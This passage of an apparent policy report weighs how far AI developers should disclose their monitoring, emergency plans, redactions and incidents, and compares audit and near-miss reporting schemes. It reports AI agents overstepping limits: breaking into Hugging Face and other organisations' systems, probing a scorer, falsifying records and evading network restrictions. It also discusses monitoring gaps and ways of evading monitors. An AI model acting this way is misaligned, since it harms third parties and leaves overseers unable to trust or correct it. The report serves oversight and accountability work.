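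But determined attackers can find things out for themselves. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) gives the example of Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz. Iran presumably worked hard to keep its operations secret, yet attackers still built a computer worm, Stuxnet, and apparently used it there successfully. People who attack a chatbot have an easier task, since they can open an account and learn from what the model refuses. Still, Natanz shows only that secrecy can fail against a very capable attacker. Secrecy may stop people with less skill or patience, who would otherwise copy a published method.

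The risk of publishing a detail is most likely to exceed the benefit when a few people could use it to do harm and it is useless to everyone else. For example, few people need to know the exact score at which a classifier blocks a biology request, but someone trying to make a pathogen could use it. Kohnfelder and Shostack reply that manuals and release notes also help attackers a little, but companies publish them because they help honest people much more. They argue that if describing a product's defences would help attackers, the product probably has a real weakness that its maker should fix.

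Their argument rests on experience and examples, and they leave testing it to others. The argument is also stronger for ordinary software, where engineers can usually repair a flaw once they know about it. Nobody knows how to build a safety classifier that never misses anything, so an AI developer may have weaknesses it cannot yet fix.

Private checking is a realistic alternative to publication where a regulator receives full information. For example, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice give the AI Office unredacted versions of their safety frameworks, which the public does not see. But Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, point out that a government body needs secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence to use such information well, and that governments still have to build these up. A regulator without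 them might overlook a problem or let attackers obtain the details. Private checking also doesn't give a hospital the information it needs to decide how far to rely on a model.

### What computer security can and cannot teach

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, a short secret that its users can easily change, has to stay hidden. Computer scientists later extended Kerckhoffs's principle to other systems under the name "open design".

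Kohnfelder and Shostack apply it to threat models, documents that describe what could go wrong with a product and how its designers have guarded against it. Apple and Google, for instance, published one for the system that warned phone users of contact with someone who had COVID-19. Many objections to that system were about designs that critics had only imagined, and the threat model let people argue about the actual design.

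A plan for withdrawing a dangerous AI model fits Kerckhoffs's principle well. The plan sets out who can order the withdrawal and how quickly staff must carry it out, and it works just as well after an attacker has read it. The passwords that staff use to switch off the model must stay secret, like the key to a cipher.

Publishing detection rules can help attackers because the rules depend partly on attackers not knowing them. Suppose a company bans any account that sends five suspicious requests in a day. Someone who knows the rule will stop at four. The company can change the number, but the new limit works only until attackers learn it too.

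Banknotes are a better model for such rules. Printers hide secret marks in them to help detect forgeries, and the public knows the marks exist but not what they are. Kohnfelder and Shostack write that banknotes should be hard to forge even if the marks became public, partly because makers of the special paper sell it to only a few customers. The marks are an extra layer of protection, and a developer can likewise keep its five-request rule secret as long as the safety of its system doesn't depend on that rule alone.

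Developers can also use checks that stay unpredictable after publication. If a company reviews a random 1% of sessions, an attacker who knows that figure still can't tell which sessions will be reviewed. An attacker who needed 200 sessions would have about an 87% chance of having at least one reviewed.

*Whetstones* (2026), a paper on malware detection, divides the details in a similar way. It describes the detector's design, training method and software, but describes the program used to attack the detector only in general terms. The researchers also stopped using the operating settings that the paper reveals. They argue that publishing the detector's details helps attackers little because malware would have to look harmless on eight measures at once to evade it. This argument applies only to a detector that is already hard to fool, so a developer with a weak one would take a greater risk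 by publishing.

Security researchers also have an established practice for handling unfixed flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair (commonly about 90 days), and then publishes. Users eventually learn what was wrong, and the deadline puts pressure on the maker to act.

Waiting to publish a flaw until it has been fixed is harder with AI. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so publishing it after one company's fix could expose the others. Fixes also don't reach every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Whoever finds a jailbreak may therefore have to warn several developers first, and may never be able to publish the exact prompts safely. But a developer can usually reveal much earlier that a jailbreak existed, what it let people do and how long it worked.

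### Which details help an attacker?

Disclosing that monitoring exists adds almost no risk, because attackers already assume that companies monitor their models, and developers have publicly described the main layers of monitoring. It may deter some people, but it gives outsiders very little information. Kohnfelder and Shostack describe the absurd extreme of this kind of disclosure, a one-sentence threat model to the effect that the company has dealt with every threat it found.

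According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its monitors covers roughly half of the text its internal agents process. After a second stage filters out false alarms, researchers review about 50 sequences of actions a week by hand. An attacker learns from this that there are gaps, but not where they are. Anthropic also acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but did not describe them. This is a sensible limit on disclosure, because the public learns that monitoring is incomplete without getting instructions for avoiding it.

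Developers have to publish some facts about monitoring coverage even if attackers can use them. An attacker might prefer an account with zero data retention, but customers who need confidentiality have to know which accounts offer it, so OpenAI and Anthropic describe the option openly.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish measures of how well they can monitor a model's written reasoning, including how often harmful behaviour gets past the monitor. Publishing an overall figure is fairly safe, because an attacker who knows that a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests still doesn't know which ones it misses.

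Publishing a detailed breakdown of a classifier's detection rate can help attackers more than publishing the overall rate. If it caught 96% of harmful requests in English but only 60% in Welsh, attackers who saw both figures would know to write in Welsh. The developer could publish the overall rate at once and the breakdown after repairing the weakness. Regulators would need the breakdown immediately, because they couldn't see the weakness from the overall rate.

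An attacker can estimate how fast staff respond by misusing a few accounts and timing the bans. Customers and potential victims can't, so they gain more from publication. Still, an attacker who knew of OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts might plan to finish within it. But an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face can succeed whether or not the attacker knows the target, so the remedy is to contain attacks faster. Developers can publish their time limits and their typical and longest response times, but not which hours have the fewest staff on duty.

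Secrecy about exact rules and thresholds is most justified when they are used to catch users, such as a ban after five suspicious requests. It is much less justified for triggers that govern the company's own conduct. If a company promises to withdraw an agent after two customers confirm break-ins, knowing this doesn't help anyone break in unnoticed. Someone might fake reports to get the agent taken offline, but the company can guard against that by checking its logs before it acts.

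The threshold for calling the police falls between these cases. People need to know the general standard to judge whether it is fair, and OpenAI described its standard to the Canadian government after the Tumbler Ridge killings. But publishing the phrases that lead reviewers to refer a user to the police would mainly help people who want to avoid a referral.

### Models that read about their own monitoring

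Publishing details about AI monitoring carries a risk that makers of locks and ciphers never faced, because the monitored model could read them. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and agents can search the web while they work. According to rud.is, Anthropic withheld details of its monitoring weaknesses specifically to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

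Some evidence supports this concern. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues, who found that an agent's awareness of being monitored reduced the monitor's performance more than extra information improved it. OpenAI's agents also spent much of the Hugging Face incident trying to learn how an automated scorer worked, so it is realistic to expect capable models to look for such information.

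The experiment concerned models' awareness that they are monitored. Secrecy can no longer prevent that awareness, because models have already been trained on years of research papers and company announcements about monitoring. Developers can still keep the specific gaps in their monitoring secret, and the case for doing so is the same as with human attackers.

Withholding details from the public also doesn't keep them from models used inside the company. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report and gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model with such access might find a description of the monitoring, or the monitoring software itself, even if Anthropic published nothing. For internal agents, limiting what each one can open may therefore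 matter more than limiting what the company publishes.

Developers can try to keep sensitive documents out of training data, but this isn't reliable. According to Claude's review, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and some tests had leaked into the training data. Developers can also avoid teaching models to evade monitors, which is useful whatever the models have read. When Anthropic added a classifier to some of its training environments in the summer of 2026, it modified the classifier so that training would not give the model an incentive to evade it.

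### Trade secrets, lawsuits and too many reports

Publication can also harm a company commercially. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allows it to remove sensitive details from its risk reports, such as its training methods and the organisations it works with. A competitor could copy a training method, and a partner may have been promised confidentiality. Disclosing that a company took nine days to notice a break-in would be embarrassing, but it's harder to see how it would help a competitor.

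Lawsuits are a more serious threat to openness. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. Charnock and colleagues warn that AI companies could face similar orders for documents they share with outside evaluators. If outside scrutiny stays voluntary, only the companies that accept it take on this legal risk. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose safety test results could lead some developers to test less rigorously.

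Kolt and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours, which would protect a company from liability arising from what it reports, as some environmental and financial rules already do. Such a rule should not excuse the conduct itself. OpenAI, for example, would still be liable for the damage its agents did to Hugging Face, but a plaintiff could not use its account of missed warnings as evidence against it. Victims might then find it harder to prove what happened. A law that requires every company to report the same facts avoids this problem, because an honest company no longer exposes itself to more risk than its competitors.

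Kolt and colleagues also propose removing companies' names from reports before other developers see them. This would protect reputations, but not in the best-known incidents of 2026, which anyone in the industry could recognise from the description.

Too much reporting causes a different problem. The Frontier Model Forum fears that trivial reports would overwhelm authorities. It adds that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, which makes the results impossible to compare. Sidhu and colleagues agree that a wider duty to report may burden companies and authorities, particularly if people have to review each report. But they also cite researchers who want every incident reported, because harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total.

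Authorities could address both concerns by asking for more detail about some incidents than others. A developer whose agents tried to get around a network restriction 1,000 times in a month could report the total, broken down by type, and write a full account only of the attempts that reached someone else's computer. Officials could compare totals over time to see whether the problem was growing, without having to read 1,000 reports.

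### What secrecy costs

When nobody outside a company can examine its safeguards, mistakes can last a long time. METR found the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring only because Anthropic let it look. The Next Web reported a similar gap, in which Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million contractor chats. A general statement that the company screens for bioweapons would not have revealed this. An emergency plan is even harder for a company to judge by itself, since it may not use the plan until an emergency.

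Secrecy also delays warnings. OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion. Whatever the reason, the delay didn't protect the portal from attackers, because the intruder was OpenAI's own model. A developer may need to keep the public from learning how a break-in worked until the weakness is fixed, but it can tell the victim privately on the day it finds out.

Withholding details also keeps other developers from learning from an incident. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic might not have searched its own records and might have gone on running tests with the same fault. Private sharing between companies could also have warned Anthropic, and it suits details that are too dangerous to publish. But the Frontier Model Forum's pilot of such sharing included only six companies, so a smaller developer or a testing firm outside that group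 would still depend on public announcements.

### Who decides what to leave out?

Most compromise proposals would give regulators or auditors the full details and the public a shorter version. Kolt and colleagues propose that companies tell governments how they train and deploy their models, and share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that company boards and, in some cases, regulators receive full audit reports, while outsiders get summaries or redacted versions.

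This works only if companies share the full version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework under which the company "may" give unredacted versions to vetted outside testers or government agencies, which does not commit it to giving them to anyone. Giving outside assessors access also risks misuse, theft and leaks, and Ziosi and colleagues find no agreement on how to prevent these while still giving assessors enough access.

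When a developer removes details from a published report, someone has to check that each removal is justified. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would "directly increase" the risk of misuse, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. It showed all the removed text to METR and to an internal team, and asked both whether the removals were appropriate.

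In a 2026 report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic used almost the same test but dropped the word "directly", so it can remove more text. It promised to show the removed text to "some external reviewers" and ask for their comments. Under both versions, the company weighs public benefit only when it removes something for commercial reasons, so it can remove a passage that slightly increases the risk of misuse even if the public would gain a lot from reading it.

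Claude reviewed the August 2026 report, in part to check for excessive redaction. According to The Next Web, Claude took 24 minutes and concluded that Anthropic had completely removed one of the most informative incidents. To its credit, Anthropic published this criticism, but readers still could not see the incident. A company's own model is also a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, as Claude acknowledged by declaring its conflict of interest at the start.

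Charnock and colleagues propose a stronger arrangement for reports by outside evaluators. The developer could remove only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. The evaluator would control the rest of the text and tell readers whether any removal affects the conclusions. Readers would then know when a reassuring summary depends on information they cannot see.

A review that checks only redactions will miss evidence the developer never put in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the Anthropic report under review had no specific redactions to comment on, but relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. Reviewers therefore also need to say which conclusions outsiders cannot check.

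Reviewers could also ask how long each removal needs to last. The reason for hiding a gap in monitoring usually disappears once the developer has closed it. California requires developers to keep the full text of redacted documents for five years, so a reviewer could check each year whether the removed passages still need to be hidden.

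## How can outsiders check what developers say?

Checking a report's redactions can show whether a company hid too much, but not whether its emergency plan works. A published plan is weak evidence that it works, because a company can write one with little effort and never test it. The staff on duty may not know the plan exists, or a cloud partner may be slow to act on it. Companies also break written commitments. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a brief form of system card), although its framework committed it to sharing test results.

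Drills, incident records, audits and staff testimony provide better evidence, because each one shows something about what people at the company actually did.

### Drills and incident records

In a drill, staff carry out the plan without a real emergency. Suppose a company has promised to withdraw its coding agent within four hours if the agent proves dangerous. One Sunday night, without warning the staff on duty, it orders them to withdraw a little-used model available in the same places. The model is gone from the company's app after 40 minutes, but a partner's cloud service takes nine hours to remove it, and two internal copies are still running the next morning. Customers and regulators would learn far more from these results than from the plan, and the company would know what to fix.

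To judge a drill, readers need to know when it took place, whether staff expected it, which copies of the model it covered, how long each step took and what failed. One success is weak evidence, because a plan that fails one time in five would still pass a single drill 80% of the time. It would pass ten independent drills in a row only about 11% of the time. Drills also can't reproduce the hardest decision, which is whether to withdraw a best-selling model. Executives may hesitate to do that even if they readily switch off a little-used one.

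Real incidents do test that decision, and the GPT-4o rollback and the withdrawal of Fable 5 gave outsiders actual times to examine. But companies write these records themselves, and OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in left out the earlier warnings. California bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that invented a drill result or an incident timeline could face penalties. That makes a published result somewhat more credible, although penalties depend on someone discovering the false statement.

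### Scoring what companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its own decisions. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm commitments.

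Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets, so low scores were to be expected. But a company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors. SaferAI may have a conflict of interest, because it helped third-placed G42 write its framework.

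The scores most relevant to deployed models were as follows:

| Criterion | Highest score | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring whether safeguards still work | Anthropic and OpenAI, 43% | Six companies at 10% or below |
| A process for spotting new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere, 50% | Nine companies at 10% or below |
| Escalating and responding to incidents | NVIDIA, 75% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere at 10% or below |
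| Letting outside evaluators report without interference | None above 0% | All 12 companies at 0% |

NVIDIA earned its 75% for committing to hold "regular safety drills" that test its emergency plans, not for the results of any drill. Anthropic received 50% for incident response because it had committed to developing procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access to models. That score means the researchers judged its written commitments to be structured but to have important gaps. It doesn't measure how often the procedures would work, and the researchers did not assess whether any company's procedures were well designed.

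Anthropic's 50% score is also out of date, because it is based on version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework now sets out how staff identify a possible incident, notify an "AI Incident Commander", assemble a team of experts and report to the authorities within the legal deadlines. This is more specific than a promise to develop procedures, so a new score might well be higher.

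Other frameworks have changed too. Meta adopted a new framework in April 2026. It requires the company's Chief AI Officer to approve deployments, and Meta says in it that it will update its published report on a model after a major incident. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its framework the same month, and OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May. In June, xAI was still using its August 2025 version.

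Scoring is most useful for showing when a company has weakened a promise. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind once listed the evidence its monitoring would use, including misuse incidents and continued testing of its safeguards. Version 3.0 of its framework replaced the list with the general term "post-market monitoring". SaferAI's researchers lowered both companies' scores. They could not tell whether either company had changed its practices, and neither company had clearly explained the new wording.

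### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute considers evidence beyond the frameworks. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including test results, lawsuits and whistleblowing. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in their own areas of expertise, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 points (F) to 4.3 (A+).

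| Company | Overall score | Answer on emergency response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Referred to its published documents |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Described its response plans and its ability to roll back models |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | None given |
| Meta | 1.32 | None given |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | Selected every measure on the list |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Did not return the survey |
| xAI | 0.65 | Did not return the survey |
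| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Did not return the survey |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Did not return the survey |

No company scored higher than a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI acknowledged in the survey that it has no written policy requiring it to notify any outside authority when a model exceeds OpenAI's own limit for unacceptable risk.

Z.AI selected every emergency-response measure on a list written by the Institute, including round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. Its answers make it appear far ahead of companies with much higher overall scores, but selecting an option takes less effort than describing a drill and gives outsiders less to check. The experts credited Z.AI with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", but gave it an F for governance and accountability. Z.AI has not published a safety framework.

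DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer, so the Institute relied on Chinese law as evidence of how they report incidents. Besides the 2023 measures on generative AI, rules on synthetic media require companies to remove illegal content, keep records and report promptly to the authorities. These duties mainly concern unlawful content, not models that escape control, and their existence doesn't show that companies comply. The experts did credit Alibaba with properly addressing an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

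The Institute notes that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments because regulators expect other things of them, which may partly explain their low grades. A company could tell officials a good deal about its emergency plans and still score badly in an index based on public evidence.

Both exercises mostly judge what companies publish or say in a survey, and the Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are true. The two are not fully independent, because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, though its own experts did the grading. Even so, SaferAI's researchers put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Institute placed Google DeepMind well ahead, partly because it also counted safety research and other evidence from outside the frameworks. A company with sound practices but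 brief documents could do badly in either exercise, and only someone with access to the company could tell that its practices were sound.

### What audits could establish

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They want auditors to examine whole companies, because an accurate finding about one product can be misleading about the rest. For example, an auditor might confirm that a company can withdraw its public chatbot but never see a more powerful model that its staff use. Outside testing can also come too late to cover internal use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had deployed a model widely among its own staff before outside testers finished their safety tests.

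The last column of this table applies the four levels to monitoring and shutdown:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What an auditor could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety classifiers on or off, and some private documents | Whether the classifiers catch test requests, and whether a written shutdown plan exists |
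| 2: moderate | Months or longer | Some internal workings of key systems, records of computing use and past incidents, and staff interviews | Whether staff followed the plan in a sample of past alerts and drills |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, detailed logs, and any system, process or decision | Whether monitoring covers all major activity, and whether a shutdown reached every significant copy |
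| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | Whether the company is secretly keeping a copy running |

OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026 shows why auditors' access matters. The company at first missed a saved version of its research model, and a level 1 auditor working from the company's own list of models would probably have missed it too. Auditors with full records of computing use would have had a better chance of finding it, if the version was using enough computing power to stand out.

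Level 1 audits are already possible. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first such audits. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. They thought level 4 might follow late that year. They recommend level 1 for all developers of frontier models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

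Level 2 would suit emergency response because the failures of 2026 mostly involved poor coordination, not fraud. For example, the staff who let OpenAI's tests continue after the alert on 27 June left records that an auditor could have read, and the auditor could have asked them why they didn't stop the tests. But level 2 auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are typical. Their conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to lapse or drop to a lower level when a company makes an important change, such as giving a model new tools.

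In the policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. Reviewers could confirm that the company had written a shutdown plan on time without testing whether the plan worked. The Future of Life Institute reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, but the institute's experts warned that such rules achieve little if companies treat them as a formality.

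### Cost, confidentiality and the shortage of auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. A company large enough to face California's strictest duties could easily afford a $1 million audit, but a start-up with $5 million in revenue would have to spend a fifth of that revenue on one.

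Developers have good reason to keep information about unreleased models confidential, but readers have less reason to trust favorable findings if a developer can block unfavorable ones. OpenAI said in its survey answers that outsiders may publish their own tests of a released model but need its approval to publish results of tests done before release, so that it can protect confidential information. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have the final say on what their own model documents report about outside tests. OpenAI also said that some testers, including government bodies, prefer to keep their full findings private.

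Auditors can inspect a company's confidential material without taking it away. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and that only part of the team sees the most sensitive material. Companies already do something similar when they let a potential buyer inspect their confidential records. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried secure hardware that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, though so far only on small systems not in public use.

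Payment can compromise auditors too. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays outside testers for their time and never makes payment depend on their conclusions. OpenAI gives testers free use of its models for their evaluations and does not regard this as a financial incentive. Even under these sensible rules, testers may worry that they will lose future work or access if they write a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to find ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies they examine.

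A shortage of qualified people makes it harder to find independent auditors. Auditors need to understand AI testing, computer security and how companies make decisions, and many people with this expertise own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical tasks if they disclose their interests. Other professions often consider an auditor's independence at risk when more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees come from one client. AI auditors would find it hard to stay below these thresholds because there are so few frontier developers. For example, a firm with six clients paying equal fees would earn about 17% of its fees from each.

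Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, and these organisations could gain work if audits became standard. But there is evidence for outside checks beyond their word, since METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring that the company had not known about.

### Staff who report problems

Employees can reveal things that a company leaves out of its records, such as a manager telling the team to ignore an alert or a "surprise" drill that everyone knew about in advance, but they need a safe way to do so. In the policy that SaferAI's researchers scored, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer and promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid people to criticise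 a company) to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Both scored at or near zero for how they investigate complaints and check that the system works.

Some companies' conduct also discourages people from speaking up. The Institute's experts criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. They found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.AI or Mistral, but that could mean staff there were content, they were afraid to complain or their complaints never became public.

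A single employee usually sees only part of what happened and may misunderstand it or hold a grudge, so their testimony is most useful when someone can check it against the company's logs. The EU's AI Office can do this because it has a confidential channel for whistleblowers and the power to demand technical records. A journalist may have no way to confirm the same story. Staff also can't report what nobody at the company has noticed. For example, Anthropic's test models broke into other organisations' systems months before anyone at Anthropic found out.

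### Investigations after an incident

Outside investigators can examine a specific failure in detail and may contradict the company, as METR did when it corrected OpenAI's explanation of why the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI set the terms of that investigation, and another company could decline to invite anyone. Investigators also depend on records that a company may already have deleted or that, as in the Hugging Face case, its agents may have falsified.

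Companies could settle the terms of an outside investigation before anything goes wrong, including which events call for one, who chooses the investigators, which logs staff must preserve and who controls the final report. Brundage and colleagues recommend a new review after a serious incident, even if the company has recently passed an audit. They also want auditors to count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors can. For example, a company could not expect a clean report if it said it had shut down every copy of a model but would not show its computing records.

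## What have researchers proposed that developers publish?

Auditors can check a company's records only if the company has kept the right ones. Several groups have proposed what developers should record about incidents and who should receive the information. Most of these proposals call for a report to an authority after something has gone wrong, so they would give the public less information than one might expect.

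### Five proposals

Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines and a template for incident reports. Under the guidelines, a developer sets a target for its mean time to detection, the average time between the start of an incident and its discovery. It decides in advance what will happen if it misses the target, such as an external audit. It also counts its false alarms and missed incidents, and rechecks its alert settings regularly and after major changes to the system. Staff can filter out repetitive alerts, but not high-severity ones. The developer documents all of this but doesn't have to publish any of it.

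The template has fields for when the incident began, when someone detected it and when the system returned to normal. The person reporting marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. On this form, OpenAI would have had to give the date it noticed the Medicare intrusion or mark that date as unknown.

In *AI Incidents*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose that compulsory incident reports include the type and severity of harm, the safeguards in place and the response, such as ending use of the system. They also want an independent agency to investigate, because some facts may not be apparent when a company files its report.

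The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, has designed a form for reporting AI incidents across borders. The form, described in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), has 29 questions, selected from 88 candidates in four existing schemes, one of them for product recalls. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, who is reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the system's name and the developer's name are optional.

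METR's sample safety framework gives developers text they can adapt to meet European and Californian rules. METR cautions that the text isn't what it would recommend if there were no such rules. The sample goes well beyond California's law on internal use. A developer using it would tell authorities every three months who can use its unreleased models, how it oversees them, what security breaches it has had and what worrying behaviour it has seen.

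Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare, to see which design suits which purpose, but they don't propose a form. They find that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. A country that wants both may need separate channels.

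| Proposal | Who reports | To whom | About what | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidhu and colleagues | Developers, businesses using the model, users and others | An external body | AI incidents | Left as an open question |
| Dixon and Frase | Companies by law; others voluntarily | An independent external body | AI incidents | Compulsory |
| Perset and colleagues | Anyone | National authorities or the OECD's incident monitor | Incidents and hazards | Count as hazards |
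| METR | The developer | The EU's AI Office and Cal OES | Serious incidents, and risks from internal use | Included if connected to a serious incident |
| Wei and Heim | Companies, staff, users and the public, through different channels | Usually a regulator for compulsory reports; possibly another agency for voluntary ones | Mainly severe harm if compulsory; a wider range if voluntary | Usually voluntary, and never punished |

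### Should near misses count?

Suppose a customer's coding agent tries to enter a water company's network and fails because the password has just changed. Dixon and Frase's proposal would require the developer to report this. The OECD's would allow anyone who knew about it to report it as a hazard. METR's text, like the EU's Code, wouldn't require a separate report.

Dixon and Frase distinguish near misses from hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event. If the developer had discovered that its agents could reach networks they should not, but none had tried, that would be a hazard. Dixon and Frase would keep hazard reporting voluntary. They want near-miss reporting to be compulsory because near misses differ from harmful incidents only in their outcome, and can also reveal what prevented the harm.

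Near misses are also far more common than harmful incidents. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A rule covering only major harm would have excluded more than 99% of these incidents. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI, partly because nobody collects the reports.

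*Deviant Machines* (2026) argues that a good reporting system would count the cases developers contained as well as their failures. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a company with few incidents has good safeguards or has been lucky.

### What aviation did, and why AI is different

The best-known model for reporting near misses is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the American aviation regulator set up in 1975 and handed to NASA to run. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so people in aviation have less reason to fear reporting to it. NASA removes identifying details from each report, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim attribute its success to these protections and to the regulator's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

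The law can require people to report and still protect their confidentiality. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives the example of the EU's aviation law, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, requires the removal of identifying details and protects people who report from punishment. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that aviation keeps airlines, regulators and accident investigators separate, and argues that without this separation companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

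Other industries have struggled to repeat aviation's success. American railways got a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. According to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

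The comparison is even weaker for AI because there are so few leading developers. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands of others. But an engineer who reports a near miss at an AI company may be one of ten people who knew about it, and competitors could probably guess which company it was.

Those competitors might also use what they learned. *FLARE-AI* (2026) found little evidence that developers share reports of flaws with one another, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. The Frontier Model Forum's small pilot is an exception.

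Wei and Heim point to other differences between aviation and AI. Labour unions help run some of aviation's voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Harm from AI can appear in any sector, so the people who see it are much more varied than airline staff. Aviation's regulator works closely with the companies it oversees, and a similar relationship in AI could lead the regulator to serve the companies' interests.

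Confidential reporting also depends on someone noticing the near miss, as pilots usually do when they nearly hit another aircraft. A confidential channel would have received nothing about Anthropic's intrusions, because for months nobody at the company noticed them. Aviation's approach would work better for a warning that staff did see, such as OpenAI's alert of 27 June. An engineer who disagreed with letting the test continue could have told an outside body without risking their job.

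*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests pooling this information through an industry centre, with rules for handling near-miss reports and different levels of access for different members. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers are well placed to collect incident data, as they already do for car safety. However, insurers would learn most from claims, and near misses rarely lead to claims.

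### Who would see what?

The next table lists nine things outsiders might want to know about a developer's monitoring and emergency plans, and shows who would see each one. It leaves out Wei and Heim because they discuss reporting channels, not the contents of a report. "Authority" means whichever body receives the reports.

| Item | Sidhu and colleagues | Dixon and Frase | Perset and colleagues | METR |
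|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection coverage | Company | Nobody | Nobody | Authority, for internal use |
| Error rates | Company | Nobody | Nobody | Authority, from tests of internal monitors |
| Time to detect | Authority | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
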